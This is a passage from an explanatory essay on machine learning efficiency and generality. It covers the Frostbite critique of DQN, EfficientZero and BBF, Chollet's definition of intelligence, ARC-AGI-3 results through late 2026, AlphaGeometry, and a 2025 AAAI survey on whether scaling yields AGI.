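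Their main example is the Atari game Frostbite. The player jumps between moving ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, and must finish it and get inside before freezing. DQN trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester who had practised for about two hours. An improved version reached 83% of the tester's score after the same 924 hours, but after its first two hours it was below 3.5%, barely better than random play.

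Lake and colleagues care even more about what a person can do with the knowledge. Someone who knows Frostbite can, on request, try to lose as quickly as possible, finish with exactly 300 points or touch every floe once. DQN would need retraining for each of these goals, because it learned which movements bring points in the ordinary game and has no separate knowledge of floes and igloos.

Lake and Tenenbaum, with Ruslan Salakhutdinov, had tested this view in 2015 with a program that represented a handwritten character as a short recipe of pen strokes. It saw one example of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best deep network in the comparison. The result is impressive, but the program worked only on handwritten characters, and its designers had to know that characters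 are made of strokes.

RL researchers responded by cutting the practice time. They made a standard test of 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play each, or about two hours per game. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero that also learned to predict the features of the next screen. Across the games, its mean score was 194% of the human tester's and its median was 109%. EfficientZero started from random weights, so an agent can reach human-level scores on average in two hours without innate knowledge of objects.

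But on Frostbite, EfficientZero scored only about 300 points. Random play scores 65 and the human tester scored 4,335, so EfficientZero closed about 5% of the gap between them. A later agent, BBF, closed about half. Each agent still learned one game at a time and couldn't switch to a new goal on request. RL research has therefore addressed the criticism about hours of practice better than the criticism about what agents understand.

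Lake and colleagues' Frostbite comparison was not quite fair, because the human tester brought a lifetime of experience to those two hours. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured the value of such experience by redrawing a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. People who played the original finished in about two minutes, while a separate group who played the redrawn version needed more than twenty. Nobody is born knowing what a ladder is for, so at least part of the human advantage is learned. Pretraining could in principle supply that part to a machine, and the genome may explain less of the advantage than the Frostbite comparison might suggest.

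### Learning an unknown game

In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose two programs play a game equally well, one after two hours of practice and the other after a thousand. If both started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up reward over all environments, doesn't separately penalize an agent for what its designers built in.

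The ARC benchmarks try to hold prior knowledge constant by relying only on what nearly everyone knows, such as objects, symmetry and simple physics. Lake and colleagues would build in similar knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews the earlier versions. For five years after ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, language models did poorly on it, until developers let them reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine more rules, and a typical one takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The top models scored 3% on these puzzles in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results table.

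ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo key and a way to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The benchmark has 135 games, 110 of them private.

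A level's score compares the number of actions the player took with the number a person needed:

Level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Credit for beating the human figure is capped, and later levels count more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1/15 to 5/15, so a machine that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

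Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people could finish each game, not that most could. The human baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by roughly the middle performer among those who completed it. Someone who finished every level but used 20% more actions than the baseline would score 69%.

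All the leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark was released. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of two models that came out soon afterwards, both of which noticed details without working out how the game as a whole worked. Claude Opus 4.7 found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a way of copying the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout because there seemed to be bricks and a paddle.

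Scores then rose within months, as figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show:

| Month of result (2026) | Model | Standard test | Best listed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
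| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

In the standard test, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from a set-up that also preserved its internal reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not get past the first level of one game in the standard test, completed all six levels when it kept its reasoning. Part of the early failure was therefore due to models losing their earlier reasoning.

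GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation. Lake and colleagues said a learner needs explicit models of this kind, and Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that a general agent will have some model of its world. But GPT-6 Astra, a network trained on text and then with reward, produced its models without anyone building them in.

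These scores may not measure what Chollet defined. His definition counts a system's experience against it, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves in the game. A model therefore loses no points for having read much of the internet and trained on thousands of other tasks. The score also leaves out the computing used. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 each, though most of the games take people only a few minutes.

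Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that this happened with the older puzzles. Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The Decoder suggests that RL on lookalike games could explain some of Opus 5's sudden gain. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Those tests came before the near-perfect scores, so they can't show how much of the later progress is general.

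Results on the benchmark give the reward route mixed support. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best machine in a six-game preview was a small convolutional network trained with RL, which scored 12.58%. The systems that now match people, however, all started from human text. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

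### Rules that a machine doesn't have to learn

Another way to rely less on reward is to write some rules by hand and let a network learn the rest. AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, combines a program of hand-written rules with a language model. The program derives everything that follows from a diagram, such as equal angles and equal lengths. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests additions to the diagram.

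Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The rules alone may not yield a proof. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. It then follows from the rules that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the two angles are equal. For harder problems the loop repeats, with one new point at a time. The language model chooses the points because there are endless options, which calls for a good guess, and the rules handle the deductions because each one must be certain.

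AlphaGeometry was trained without reward or human proofs. Its designers generated random diagrams, applied the rules to them and kept about 100 million theorems with their proofs. The language model learned from these to predict useful additions to a diagram. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. The rules alone solved 14, or 18 with additions chosen by human-designed methods.

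Based on these figures, the learned part solved about seven problems that hand-written methods could not, but that may be an overestimate. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the rules with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 of the 30 without any learning. A good part of the success therefore came from decades of human work on geometry.

General methods soon caught up. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, including the geometry problem, by writing proofs in ordinary language without a geometry program. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would have predicted this. However, explicit rules are still used in mathematics to check proofs, as in Lean.

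The ARC competitions show a similar trade-off. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from Cognizant's lab, describes a network with 75 million weights whose design preserves the two-dimensional layout of the puzzle grids. Starting from random weights, it trained and answered in a little over four hours on a single chip. It scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, matching much larger language models, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Designing the network for these puzzles saved a great deal of computing but limited what it could solve.

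Some systems now write their own rules. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, for a small language model that plays by writing and running programs. Tufa Labs also won the final competition, with a score of 72.56%. The rules in such a system are as explicit as AlphaGeometry's, but the model has to work them out for each game, so nobody needs to know them in advance.

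### What researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About 67% of the respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* links the result to weaknesses the report found in current systems, including poor long-term planning and the inability to learn continuously.

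The question behind the 76% figure covered all current approaches, though people often cite it as a verdict on language models. It is also unclear what "current" included, because DeepSeek had published R1 only two months before the report and training models to reason with RL was still new. Someone who answered "unlikely" because they expected pretraining to level off could have been right even if pretraining and RL together lead to AGI.

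The survey's respondents chose to take part, and most worked outside the companies with the strongest models. Their judgement of what those models lacked was reasonable when the best model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but within eighteen months it was out of date for that test. The survey shows that doubts about scaling were common among researchers. It does not support LeCun, Lake, Chollet or Sutton in particular, since all four could have answered "unlikely" for different reasons.
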